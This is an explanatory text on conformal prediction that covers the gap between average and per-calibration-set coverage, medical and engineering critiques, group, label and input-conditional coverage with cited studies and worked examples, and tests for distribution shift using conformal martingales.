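The five numbers from the coverage proof, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 15 in random order, show that without independence, coverage for a given calibration set can be far from the average. Let each number be its own score and let α = 0.2, so that the threshold is the largest of the first four. The first four numbers determine the last, so coverage given the calibration set is 0% when the 15 comes last and 100% otherwise. The average over all orders is still the guaranteed 80%.

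Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the stricter guarantee requires the quantiles of the calibration scores to get close to the true quantiles as n grows, which exchangeability alone doesn't ensure. Marques shows that long-run coverage follows from a condition between the two assumptions, namely that the calibration examples are exchangeable with an unlimited sequence of future ones. Under this condition, the whole sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences by de Finetti's theorem. The Beta law holds for each sequence in the mixture, so it also holds for the share of future labels that the sets contain. The five numbers don't meet this condition because the sequence stops after the fifth.

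Full conformal prediction can lack the stricter guarantee even for i.i.d. data. In split conformal prediction, the calibration scores are independent once the model is fixed, whereas in the full procedure every score depends on the whole dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an extreme case for features that vary continuously:

1. Use the features to give each example a code from 0 to n−1, with all codes equally likely.
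2. To score an example, add up the codes of all the other examples and divide by n.
3. Give the example a score of 1 if the remainder is below a cut-off slightly less than αn, and a score of 0 otherwise.

The sum for a new example contains only the codes of the n old examples, so for a given dataset every new example gets the same score. That score is 1 in nearly a fraction α of datasets. In those datasets, usually fewer than a fraction α of the old examples also score 1, so the procedure rejects every label. With α = 0.1 and a large n, coverage is therefore zero for all future examples in nearly 10% of datasets. Nobody would choose this score in practice, and Angelopoulos and colleagues expect ordinary scores often to behave well, but a proof for the full procedure would need a further condition on the score.

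A weaker remedy works for any method with marginal coverage. If the average error rate over calibration sets is at most αδ, the error rate can exceed α for at most a fraction δ of them. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires a target coverage of 99.5%, which takes at least 199 calibration examples and usually gives much larger prediction sets.

### The criticism from medicine

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the usual guarantee does not fit clinical practice. The guarantee applies to a hospital that collects a new calibration set before each round of predictions, but real hospitals calibrate once, or rarely, because labelled medical data are scarce. Kladny and colleagues also fear that inexperienced clinicians will use calibration sets that are too small, because advocates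 of the method often say the guarantee holds for sets of any size.

Kladny and colleagues tested this on images of nine types of colon tissue. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images, drew many calibration sets from other images, and measured each set's coverage at a 90% target. With 10 images per set, average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. Coverage below 85% disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

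The Beta law predicts almost exactly these results, with coverage below 85% for 19.7% of calibration sets of 10 images and 1.5% of sets of 200, so the experiment reveals no failure of the theory. The criticism is convincing as a warning about how people read the guarantee. A clinic with ten calibration images has about a one in five chance of coverage below 85%, and the advertised 90% does not show that risk.

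Guarantees for a single calibration set can be useful even when the set is not very large, contrary to another claim by Kladny and colleagues. With 100 examples, a user of the ordinary threshold can claim coverage of at least 84.8% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, 29 examples are enough to claim 90% if the user accepts larger prediction sets. But with ten examples, the best available claim is 74.1%, which few clinicians would accept.

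Engineers may also have few calibration examples. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) studies fast models that replace slow simulations, for example of the stress on an aircraft. An engineer may want a separate threshold for each region of the aircraft, but even a large dataset may contain few examples per region. In the paper's simulations with 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, about 46% of predictors had coverage below 90%, and about 10% had coverage below 86%.

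They propose that the user choose a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, and that a program then find the right calibration score. They present this guarantee as new, but it has the same form as Vovk's from 2012. Their more practical contribution is free software, which can also calculate the minimum coverage of an existing predictor (the last column of the first table) and the number of examples to collect. If the intervals are too wide to be useful, the user can lower either the minimum coverage or the confidence level.

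### A Bayesian reading

So far the population has been fixed and the calibration set random. In practice, a user knows the calibration scores but not the population. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) reformulates conformal prediction from this point of view.

The n calibration scores divide the population of scores into n+1 parts: those below the smallest calibration score, those between the smallest and the next, and so on. We don't know how large each part is. Snell and Griffiths treat every way of dividing the total of 1 among the parts as equally probable, so each part averages 1/(n+1). If the threshold is the k-th smallest score, the error rate is the total size of the n+1−k parts above it, which averages

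(n+1−k)/(n+1).

Choosing the smallest k that keeps the average error rate at or below α gives the ordinary conformal threshold. The full distribution of the error rate again implies that coverage follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. With 100 examples, this predictor therefore has coverage of at least 85% with probability 94.5%.

The approach is more useful for errors that come in degrees, such as the share of objects in a photograph that the prediction set omits. *Conformal risk control* extends split conformal prediction to such errors. It keeps the average error below a target, but again only on average over calibration sets. Snell and Griffiths compared conformal risk control with a version of their method that aims to meet the target with 95% probability. They ran 10,000 trials on a large photograph collection, each with 1,000 calibration images.

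| Method | Trials in which the error exceeded the target | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Bayesian method, 95% | 5.11% | 3.04 |
| Older method with a high-probability guarantee | 0.0% | 3.57 |

The Bayesian method produced sets only 4% larger than those of conformal risk control. But it can be very conservative, because it uses the worst error consistent with each part of the population. In a simulation with ten calibration examples, its error exceeded the target in only 0.11% of trials.

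The method doesn't specify a prior, but this doesn't make it free of prior opinion. Someone who already knew a lot about the model's errors would not consider all divisions of the population equally probable after seeing the scores.

### Why 90% confidence is not a 90% probability

Snell and Griffiths quote a complaint by the physicist Edwin Jaynes about confidence intervals. In his example, an astronaut about to leave for Mars wants to know the probability that this spacecraft will last, so a 95% confidence statement about an imaginary population of similar spacecraft is little comfort.

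The Bayesian reading considers the calibration set the user has instead of an imaginary population of calibration sets, but the resulting probability still concerns the predictor's average performance over future examples. Boman similarly notes that in ordinary conformal prediction, nobody can state the probability that a specific prediction set contains the true label.

This would be true even if we knew that a calibrated predictor had coverage of exactly 90%. The chance that a set contains the true label depends on the input, except for the empty set, where it is 0%, and the full set, where it is 100%. For the hard image, the single label in the set was right only 46% of the time. Calculating the probability for one particular set requires a model of how labels depend on features, and conformal prediction avoids that kind of assumption.

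### Checking coverage on fresh data

The most direct check is to apply the calibrated predictor to m fresh labelled examples and count how many sets contain the true label. Chance affects the result twice, through the choice of calibration set and through the choice of test set. Writing p for k/(n+1), Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for the standard deviation of the observed coverage becomes

√( p(1−p)(n+m+1) / (m(n+2)) ).

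Suppose we calibrate on 100 examples, and the prediction sets for 430 of 500 test examples (86%) contain the true label. The formula gives a standard deviation of 3.2 points around an expected 90.1%, so the result is 1.3 standard deviations low and gives no reason to suspect the program. With 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation would be 1.6 points, and the same 86% would be 2.4 standard deviations low, which would justify looking for mistakes.

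To check whether this particular predictor is good enough, we can calculate an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion, because the threshold is now fixed and only the test set is random. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which remains reliable for proportions close to 1. For 430 covered examples out of 500, it runs from about 83% to 89%, so this predictor's coverage is probably below 90%, even though the program may be correct. The user can add the 500 test examples to the calibration set and recalibrate, but any further check then needs new data.

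Checking the program more precisely takes many calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest reusing the same held-out data:

1. Calculate the scores of all n+m held-out examples once and store them.
2. Shuffle the scores, use n of them to set the threshold, and record the share of the other m at or below it.
3. Repeat this R times and average the results.
4. Compare the average with k/(n+1). Its standard deviation is the one above divided by √R.

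With n = m = 1,000 and R = 100, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.13 percentage points, so an average of 89% would point to a mistake.

This second check tests the program but not the data. Shuffling makes any fixed list of scores exchangeable, so if there are no ties, the average approaches k/(n+1) regardless of the scores' values or source. Only fresh data can show whether the scores in the list differ from those of new examples.

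### Common mistakes and how they show

The table lists the typical signs of five mistakes at a target coverage of 90%. In the rows on training data and model choice, the repeated splits use only the data involved in the mistake.

| Mistake | Average over repeated splits | Result on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Using n instead of n+1 (100 examples) | 89.1% | usually within the normal spread |
| Rounding up in the wrong place (1,000 examples) | 99.9% | close to 100% |
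| Calibrating on the training data | about 90% | can be far too low |
| Choosing the model on the calibration set | about 90% | somewhat too low |
| Choosing α after seeing each set | no sign | too many misses at some of the stated levels |

*Using n instead of n+1* lowers average coverage from 91/101 to 90/101 when there are 100 calibration examples. This one-point drop is small compared with the normal spread of three points, so a single test rarely reveals it. But the chance that coverage falls below 85% rises from 5.5% to 9.9%.

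Rounding up in the wrong place is an easy programming mistake. The threshold is the quantile of the calibration scores at level ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/n, but one of the code samples in Angelopoulos and Bates's introduction divides by n before rounding up. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, this turns 0.9009 into 1, so the threshold becomes the largest calibration score.

*Calibrating on the training data* makes the threshold too low, as in the earlier example of the memorising model. Suppose we fit a linear regression with 50 normally distributed features to 100 examples. In theory, the standard deviation of its errors is about 0.71 times that of the noise on those examples and about 1.42 times on new ones. A threshold that covers 90% of the training errors then covers only about 59% of the new ones.

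*Choosing the model or the score on the calibration set* has a similar effect. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an analyst who compares two models and keeps the one with the smaller average error on the calibration set. That model's errors are small partly by chance, and the same errors set its threshold. Suppose ten models have the same error distribution but make independent errors, and the analyst keeps the one with the narrowest intervals. Average coverage falls to about 85% with 100 calibration examples, and to between 88% and 89% with 1,000. Real models tend to make similar errors, which reduces the loss. The remedy is to divide the data into three parts, for training, choosing between models, and calibration.

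*Choosing α after seeing each set* invalidates the stated level. For example, a user might switch from 90% to 80% when the 90% set seems too large, and to 99% when the 99% set still has only one label. Each level's guarantee applies to all examples taken together, not to the subset for which the user chose that level. To detect the problem, we can group fresh predictions by their stated level and compare each group's coverage with that level.

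E-values, which the first version of conformal prediction used, allow this freedom. For non-negative scores, one e-value for a candidate label y is

E(y) = (n+1) × S_{n+1} / (S_1 + … + S_{n+1}),

the candidate's score divided by the average of all n+1 scores. For the true label, exchangeability makes this average 1 (if all the scores are 0, we set it to 1). We keep y if E(y) < 1/α. Colombo notes that work on conformal e-values uses *Markov's inequality*, by which a non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α. This gives the usual coverage for a fixed α.

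The user may choose α by any rule, even after seeing the sets. A miss means that E(Y_{n+1}) is at least 1/α. If we count each miss as 1/α and each success as 0, the count never exceeds E(Y_{n+1}), so it averages at most 1. A miss at the 5% level counts as 20 and a miss at the 20% level as 5, so a user can't gain by claiming more confidence than the data support. With p-values, 99 calibration examples and no ties, the corresponding average can be as high as 5.2 rather than at most 1.

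E-value sets are much wider. For the 19 delivery errors used earlier, which sum to 90.9 minutes, the ordinary interval at α = 0.1 was the prediction plus or minus 9.6 minutes, while the e-value interval is plus or minus 90.9 minutes. Squaring the errors narrows the e-value interval to plus or minus 25.6 minutes and would leave the ordinary interval unchanged. Most users will find it easier to fix α in advance.

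## Coverage for particular groups, labels and inputs

Overall coverage of 90% can hide very poor coverage for some people. Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and one patient in ten is under 25. If the intervals contain the true value for 95% of the older patients and only 45% of the younger ones, overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The marginal guarantee holds, but intervals for young patients miss the true value more than half the time. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme case, in which 95% intervals miss for every patient under 25 but cover the other patients often enough to keep overall coverage at 95%. This is possible only if under-25s make up at most 5% of all patients. A larger calibration set doesn't close such a gap, because it only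 brings overall coverage closer to the target.

### Gaps by class and patient group

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, measured coverage on HAM10K, a collection of skin images showing seven conditions. They trained five neural networks, which were about 78% accurate, and calibrated them on samples of 500 images. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for nevi (ordinary moles) and below it for the other six classes, including melanoma. Nevi are common, so their scores largely determine the threshold. The gaps appeared even though the study used the cumulative-probability score (APS), which aims for even coverage across inputs.

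Mehrtens and colleagues give only an invented example of coverage differing between patient groups, with 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa measured such gaps in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025), using Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical photographs with 114 skin conditions and six skin types. At a 90% target, coverage for the worst-covered skin type was 86%. That gap is much smaller than in the invented example, but the sets were large, averaging 27 conditions.

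### Sets with only two labels

Mehrtens and colleagues also doubt that prediction sets are useful when there are few classes. If the only labels are benign and malignant, a set that contains both gives a doctor little information. When they grouped the seven skin conditions under these two headings, most sets contained conditions of both kinds.

They add that a coverage of 90% doesn't determine how useful the sets are. The sets could be 80% correct single labels, 10% wrong single labels and 10% both labels, or they could be 10% wrong single labels and 90% both labels. The second case is a worst case, since the method would have to return a single label only when that label is wrong. A clinic can count the sets of each kind on test data before using the method. If most contain both labels, the clinic needs a better classifier or a lower confidence level.

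Some researchers keep only the single-label sets to raise accuracy. Mehrtens and colleagues object that conformal prediction doesn't control accuracy among those sets. They recommend *selective classification*, which accepts a prediction only when the classifier's confidence is above a cut-off, and chooses that cut-off to guarantee a given accuracy with high probability.

### A separate threshold for each group

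If we know the groups in advance, we can calibrate each one separately. *Mondrian conformal prediction*, whose name refers to Piet Mondrian's paintings of rectangles, puts every example into exactly one category. It compares the new example only with the calibration examples in the same category:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration examples in the category with a score of at least S_{n+1}) / (1 + number of calibration examples in the category).

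If all the examples are exchangeable, those within a category are exchangeable too, so the usual proof applies to each category:

P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) | category of the new example) ≥ 1 − α.

In the blood-pressure example, suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg for older patients and 16.4 for younger ones. A single threshold of 9.8 gives 95% coverage for older patients and 45% for younger ones. Separate thresholds of about 8.2 and 27.0 give 90% in both groups. The older patients' intervals become narrower, the younger patients' intervals become nearly three times as wide, and the average width rises by only 3%.

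Calibrating each group separately requires more calibration data. About 100 of the 1,000 calibration patients are under 25, so their coverage varies more from one calibration set to another than that of the older patients. To get 1,000 young patients by random sampling, the clinic would need about 10,000 patients. Vovk suggests keeping at least about 100 examples in a typical category. Combining six skin types, two sexes and seven conditions gives 84 categories, which would require about 8,400 examples even if all were equally common. Mehrtens and colleagues also mention the objection that a clinic with so many labelled images might do better to train the classifier on them.

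The category can also be the label. In this *label-conditional* version, each candidate label has its own threshold, which comes from the calibration examples with that label. The guarantee is

P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) | Y_{n+1} = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y.

At α = 0.1, at least 90% of patients with melanoma get a prediction set that contains melanoma. The guarantee doesn't limit how many patients without melanoma also get such a set. If fewer than nine calibration images show melanoma, every set at this α contains it.

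Vovk tested this version on 4,601 messages, some spam and some genuine email, with 999 of them for calibration. These are averages over eight random splits at α = 0.05:

| Result | One threshold | One threshold per label |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on genuine email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Errors on spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Sets with both labels | 0.41% | 1.15% |

Separate thresholds removed nearly all of the difference but produced a few more sets with both labels. They also let the user choose a different α for each label. Losing a genuine email is worse than receiving some spam, so a filter could allow 1% errors on genuine email and 10% on spam.

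### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

Taken to its limit, this approach would make every x its own group:

P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) | X_{n+1} = x) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution and almost every x,

where "almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. With continuous features, such as exact weight, no two patients share the same x, so no x has calibration examples of its own.

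Vovk, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that any method with this property is useless for continuous features. In regression, whatever the distribution, its sets have infinite expected length at almost every x. In classification, every label, however implausible, is in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With nine diagnoses and α = 0.1, the set contains at least 8.1 of them on average, which is no better than the random choice, described earlier, between all nine diagnoses and an empty set.

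To see why, suppose a method provides this guarantee using 1,000 labelled examples. Choose a region of inputs that each example has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in. The chance that none of the 1,000 examples falls in the region is then 99.9%. Now suppose a second population is identical to the first outside the region, but its labels inside the region are spread evenly from −L to L, where L is very large.

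Samples from the two populations almost always look the same, so the method returns the same sets for both. In the second population, those sets must contain the true label 90% of the time inside the region. If L is large enough, a set of any fixed length almost never contains the true label there. The sets must therefore be longer than any given length in nearly 90% of samples from either population, and choosing a smaller region brings this figure up to 90%.

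The argument depends on a region without data. If a value of x has positive probability, as a blood group does, examples with that value accumulate and we can calibrate on them alone. The argument also depends on the second population being possible, which it isn't if we assume a normal linear model or assume that the distribution of labels changes smoothly with x. On real data, a good score may still give close to 90% coverage at nearly every x, but the theorem shows that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution.

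### Any group above a minimum size

A natural compromise is to ignore very small groups. Barber and colleagues consider a guarantee of 1 − α coverage for every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population, including groups no one specified in advance.

Ordinary conformal prediction achieves this at the error level αδ. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, the overall coverage must be 99.5%. Even if the 0.5% of patients whose intervals miss all belong to one group of 10%, that group's error rate is 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that, for continuous features, no method with this guarantee can do essentially better. The groups can have any shape, so a limited sample can't show which tenth of the population has the largest errors.

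They then restrict the groups to a chosen collection, such as all balls in feature space, each containing similar patients. Their method calculates a threshold for every large enough group in the collection, then gives each x the highest threshold among those groups that contain it. Coverage is at least 1 − α in every group in the collection whose probability is at least δ.

The usefulness of the resulting sets depends on how rich the collection of groups is. Barber and colleagues measure this richness by the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For balls, it is the number of features plus one. If the VC dimension is small compared with δn, the thresholds are close to the best that this approach allows. If the groups can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 points, a method with this guarantee for all exchangeable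 data is again no better than calibrating at αδ.

### Overlapping groups and reweightings

Taking the highest threshold can be slow and can give needlessly large sets. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a better method for overlapping groups. They start from the fact that coverage equals 1 − α at almost every x exactly when

E[ f(X_{n+1}) × (I − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f,

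where I is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 if not. Setting f = 1 everywhere gives marginal coverage. Setting f = 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage in that group. The user chooses a family of functions between these extremes, and the method works as follows:

1. Write the threshold as a function g(x) from the same family. For groups, g(x) is a sum with one term for each group that contains x.
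2. For each candidate label, add its score to the calibration scores.
3. Fit g to these n+1 scores by quantile regression at level 1 − α.
4. Keep the label if its score is at most g(x_{n+1}).

Changing one group's term moves the threshold for all members of that group, so the penalties in quantile regression balance when about a fraction α of the group's scores lie above the threshold. The fit treats the new example like the others, so the score of a new example from that group also lies above the threshold about a fraction α of the time. The model itself needs no refitting, and a program can find the highest acceptable score without trying every candidate.

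For i.i.d. data and any group G in the list,

When a new input X_{n+1} belongs to group G, the probability that its prediction set C(X_{n+1}) contains the true label Y_{n+1} satisfies 1 − α ≤ P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) | X_{n+1} ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n+1) × P(X ∈ G)).

With 1,000 calibration examples, five groups and α = 0.1, coverage in a group that makes up 20% of the population is between 90% and 92.5%. The upper bound requires scores with a continuous distribution. The lower bound is no longer guaranteed if the new example is left out of the fit. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage without the new example was clearly too low when there were five to ten coefficients per 100 calibration examples.

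The guarantee applies to the listed groups but not to their intersections. Suppose a population has equal numbers of older women, older men, younger women and younger men. If coverage is 80% for older women and younger men, and 100% for older men and younger women, then it is 90% for women, men, older people and younger people. To extend the guarantee to older women, the user has to list them as a group.

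The family can also include functions that don't describe groups. Any f in the family that is never negative can act as a weight that makes some inputs more common than others, and coverage is at least 1 − α under each such reweighting. Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in US communities, with 650 calibration examples and a 90% target. Their family of functions included the shares of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. Over 200 random splits, their method reached the target when they weighted communities by each of these shares, while split conformal prediction reached it only without weighting.

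A family with infinitely many dimensions could fit every score perfectly, and the prediction sets would then contain every label. Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalise complicated thresholds. With this penalty, coverage can fall below 1 − α, but the fitted threshold gives an estimate of the shortfall for each reweighting. In the crime data, estimated coverage was too low for communities with older residents and too high for those with high incomes.

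*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends group coverage guarantees to overlapping groups defined by features and labels together, such as older patients with melanoma. Its bound on a group's coverage error is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weak for rare groups.

### Thresholds that depend on trust in the model

It is hard to know which groups to list when there are hundreds of features. Kaur and colleagues reduce the features to two numbers, the classifier's highest probability and a *trust score*. The trust score is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of any class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. It is the inverse of the nearest-neighbour ratio in the iris example. When a confident prediction has a low trust score, it is likely to be wrong,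 and ordinary sets tend to miss the true label.

They fit the threshold as a polynomial in these two numbers, using the method of Gibbs and colleagues. For comparison, they divided the inputs into groups by confidence and trust and set a separate threshold for each group. The table shows the average gap between coverage in these groups and 90%, in percentage points, followed by the average number of labels per set. The long-tailed collections have many rare classes.

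| Images | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.4; 4.3 labels | 8.0; 7.2 labels | 4.4; 22.4 labels |
| Places365 | 5.8; 14.2 labels | 2.4; 12.8 labels | 4.4; 16.0 labels |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | 4.5; 50.4 labels | 3.0; 46.6 labels | 2.2; 58.6 labels |
| Places365, long-tailed | 5.6; 43.5 labels | 4.6; 38.5 labels | 1.7; 37.1 labels |

The polynomial made coverage more even on all four collections. On ImageNet, its prediction sets were five times as large and the improvement was two points, although Kaur and colleagues write that the sets are not significantly larger. On the skin photographs, it raised coverage for the worst-covered skin type from 86% to 87%, a difference within the margin of error.

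The paper also states a guarantee for every combination of a confidence range and a trust range. However, the thresholds in that result have one term for each confidence range and one for each trust range, so they guarantee coverage for each range separately but not for the combinations, as with age and sex above. For the polynomial used in the experiments, the guarantee covers reweightings by non-negative polynomials of the same degree.

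### Thresholds from nearby examples

Another approach gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new one. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes a version that weights them by their closeness to a fixed centre x₀. Coverage is then at least 1 − α on average over new inputs drawn from around x₀. Each new centre requires a new set of thresholds.

Using the new input itself as the centre would break the symmetry between the examples, because the new example would always be at the centre and the others would not. *Randomly localized conformal prediction*, which Rohan Hore and Rina Foygel Barber introduced, avoids this by choosing a centre at random near the new input. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

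1. Draw a centre at random from all points within a distance h of the new input.
2. Find the calibration examples within h of that centre.
3. Apply split conformal prediction using only these examples.

Given the centre, the new input has the same distribution as the inputs of those calibration examples, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − α. More elaborate versions reduce the weight gradually with distance.

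Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, prove how close this method comes to coverage at individual inputs. They assume i.i.d. data, scores whose distribution changes smoothly with x, and a density of inputs that is nowhere below some p_min > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the coverage at every x within h of the drawn centre then differs from 1 − α by at most a constant times

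h^β + √(r) + r, where r = log(4/δ) / (n × p_min × h^d).

Here d is the number of features and β, at most 1, measures smoothness. A similar bound limits how much the set's length differs from that of the ideal set for the same score. Earlier work by Min and colleagues bounded coverage at a given x only on average over calibration sets and random centres.

A small h makes the neighbours more similar to the new input but leaves fewer of them. With the best h, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−β/(2β+d)). For β = 1, halving the error takes about 8 times as many examples with one feature and about 4,000 times as many with ten. The method is therefore practical only when there are few features, or when they can be reduced to a few. The constant in the bound depends on unknown properties of the distribution, so a user can't turn the bound into a percentage.

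Conrad and colleagues find that localization adds little if the score already adapts to the input. If the quantile estimates in conformalized quantile regression are perfect, the same threshold works at every x, so it is better to use all the calibration examples to set it. Localization helps when the score does not adapt to the input or the estimates are poor.

### How many inputs can have low coverage

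Even without smoothness or a new method, marginal coverage limits how widespread poor coverage can be. Colombo observes that the error rates at individual inputs average at most α. They can therefore exceed α/δ for at most a fraction δ of inputs, so coverage is

at least 1 − α/δ for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs.

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, coverage is at least 50% for at least 80% of inputs. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the bound becomes trivial when δ is small. With δ = 0.1, for example, it guarantees only that coverage is at least zero for 90% of inputs.

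A second bound uses V, the variance of coverage across inputs:

at least 1 − α − √(V(1−δ)/δ) for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs.

In the blood-pressure example with one threshold, V is 0.0225 if coverage is constant within each age group. The second bound then guarantees at least 45% coverage for 90% of patients, which is exactly the coverage of the younger group. If we know nothing about V and substitute its largest possible value, α(1−α), the second bound is no better than the first wherever either is above zero.

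The user has to estimate V. Colombo estimates it from the coverage among the nearest neighbours of each test input. On four datasets at α = 0.05, the estimates were between 0.007 and 0.015. If V is 0.01, the second bound guarantees coverage of at least 65% for 90% of inputs, compared with 50% from the first bound. But using the second bound with an estimate of V requires a limit on the estimation error. No finite sample can provide that limit without further assumptions, and Colombo's experiments set the error to zero.

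The estimates are also noisy. On the crime data, each averages only about five neighbours, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.95 × 0.05 / 5, or 0.0095, even if coverage were 95% everywhere. The reported values for those data, from 0.007 to 0.010, are no larger than that. This noise makes the bound too cautious, but averaging over neighbours can also hide a small region with very low coverage.

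## When new data differ from the calibration data

The coverage proof assumes that the new example is interchangeable with the calibration examples. If it comes from a different population, or if the population changes over time, coverage can fall below the promised level. Collecting more calibration examples from the old population doesn't help.

### Two failures

The handwritten digits in the earlier experiments come from the US Postal Service (USPS). The first 7,291 images usually serve as training data and the last 2,007 as test data, and the two parts differ systematically. Shafer and Vovk went through the images in order, predicting each digit at 95% confidence from all the images before it. They then shuffled the 9,298 images and repeated the experiment.

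| Order | Errors in the first 7,291 | Errors in the last 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 382 (5.2%) | 169 (8.4%) |
| Shuffled | 368 (5.0%) | 102 (5.1%) |

At an error rate of 5%, we would expect about 100 errors in the last 2,007 images, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the 169 observed are far more than chance would produce. Of these errors, 142 were empty sets, which are easy to notice. The other 1,865 sets each held one digit, and 27 of those digits were wrong.

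Eniolade (2026) reports a much worse failure in a study of chronic kidney disease (CKD), *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. Eniolade trained five models on patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, calibrated them for 90% coverage, and tested them on other patients from the same hospital and on patients from a hospital in Boston.

| Model | Coverage, Vellore (61 patients) | Coverage, Boston (97 patients) | Average labels per set, Boston |
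|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 1.00 |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees | 97% | 23% | 0.47 |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 0.99 |

Eniolade presents the Boston data as a stress test, not as an estimate of how the models would perform in a clinic. The data come from a small demonstration dataset, and seven of the 24 features were missing for every patient. Eniolade filled these in with typical values from Vellore.

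Coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so the 80% coverage for logistic regression can't be due to its inaccurate probabilities, which is the explanation Eniolade gives.

Chance is a better explanation. With only 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients, we would expect the sets to cover about 55 test patients, with a standard deviation of 3.3. They covered 49, and the probability of covering 49 or fewer is about 6%. Testing five models also makes it more likely that one result will be low by chance.

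The paper describes the score as one minus the probability of the most likely class, rather than of the true label. Calibrating with that score would be a mistake because it hides the model's errors. With two classes, that score never exceeds 0.5, so a set could contain both labels only if they were exactly equally probable. But four of the logistic regression's 61 sets contained both labels, so the program probably used the true label.

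Chance can't explain the Boston results, which are more than 13 standard deviations below the target. The drop in the share of patients with kidney disease, from 62.5% in Vellore to 23.7% in Boston, can't explain the lost coverage either, although Eniolade lists it first among the causes of the models' failure. The random forest's sets missed only two of the 61 Vellore patients. Even if both were among the 23 without the disease, coverage with Boston's mix of patients would still be about 93%. The features of patients with the same diagnosis must therefore have differed between the hospitals, and the seven filled-in features are one obvious difference.

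### Three kinds of change

The right repair depends on what has changed. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of the features changes, but the labels depend on the features in the same way as before. For example, a clinic might start to treat more young people, while a drug still has the same effect on people of a given age. In *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change, but examples with a given label look the same as before. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, gives the example of cold, flu and Covid-19 becoming more or less common while their symptoms stay the same. If a new variant causes different symptoms, Vovk calls the change *concept shift*.

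### Betting against exchangeability

If the true labels arrive one at a time, we can test whether the data are exchangeable. If they are, the smoothed p-values of the true labels are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as the section on the coverage proof explained. Too many small p-values are a sign that recent examples look stranger than earlier ones.

The test works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A bet is a non-negative function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, and the gambler's capital after t examples is

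M_t = f_1(p_1) × f_2(p_2) × … × f_t(p_t).

If the data are exchangeable, each factor averages 1, so no strategy makes the capital grow on average. Probability theorists call the capital in such a fair game a *martingale*, and this one is a *conformal test martingale*. By Ville's inequality, proved in 1939, the probability that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. We can therefore check the capital after every example and reject exchangeability at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20.

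One possible bet is f(p) = 1/(2√p), which pays well when p is small and halves the capital when p is 1. The p-values 0.04, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.09 multiply the capital by 2.5, 1, 5 and 1.67. This brings it to 20.8, which is enough to reject exchangeability after four examples.

Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, applied this test to the USPS digits, averaging over a family of similar bets. The capital fell to about 0.01 on the shuffled digits and grew to 2.0 × 10^10 in the original order. They also developed a strategy that estimates the distribution of past p-values and bets on the values where they cluster, even if those are not near 0. This strategy ended with slightly less capital on the digits, 3.9 × 10^8, but it was needed to detect the change in a set of satellite data.

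Vovk later separated the evidence for the two kinds of change in the digits. To test for concept shift, he compared each image only with images of the same digit, so that changes in the digits' frequencies had no effect. The capital reached about 10^10, with most of the growth in the last 2,007 images. To test for label shift, he gave all images of the same digit the same score, and the capital exceeded 10^18. These results suggest that both the frequencies of the digits and their appearance changed, although other scores often gave different results.

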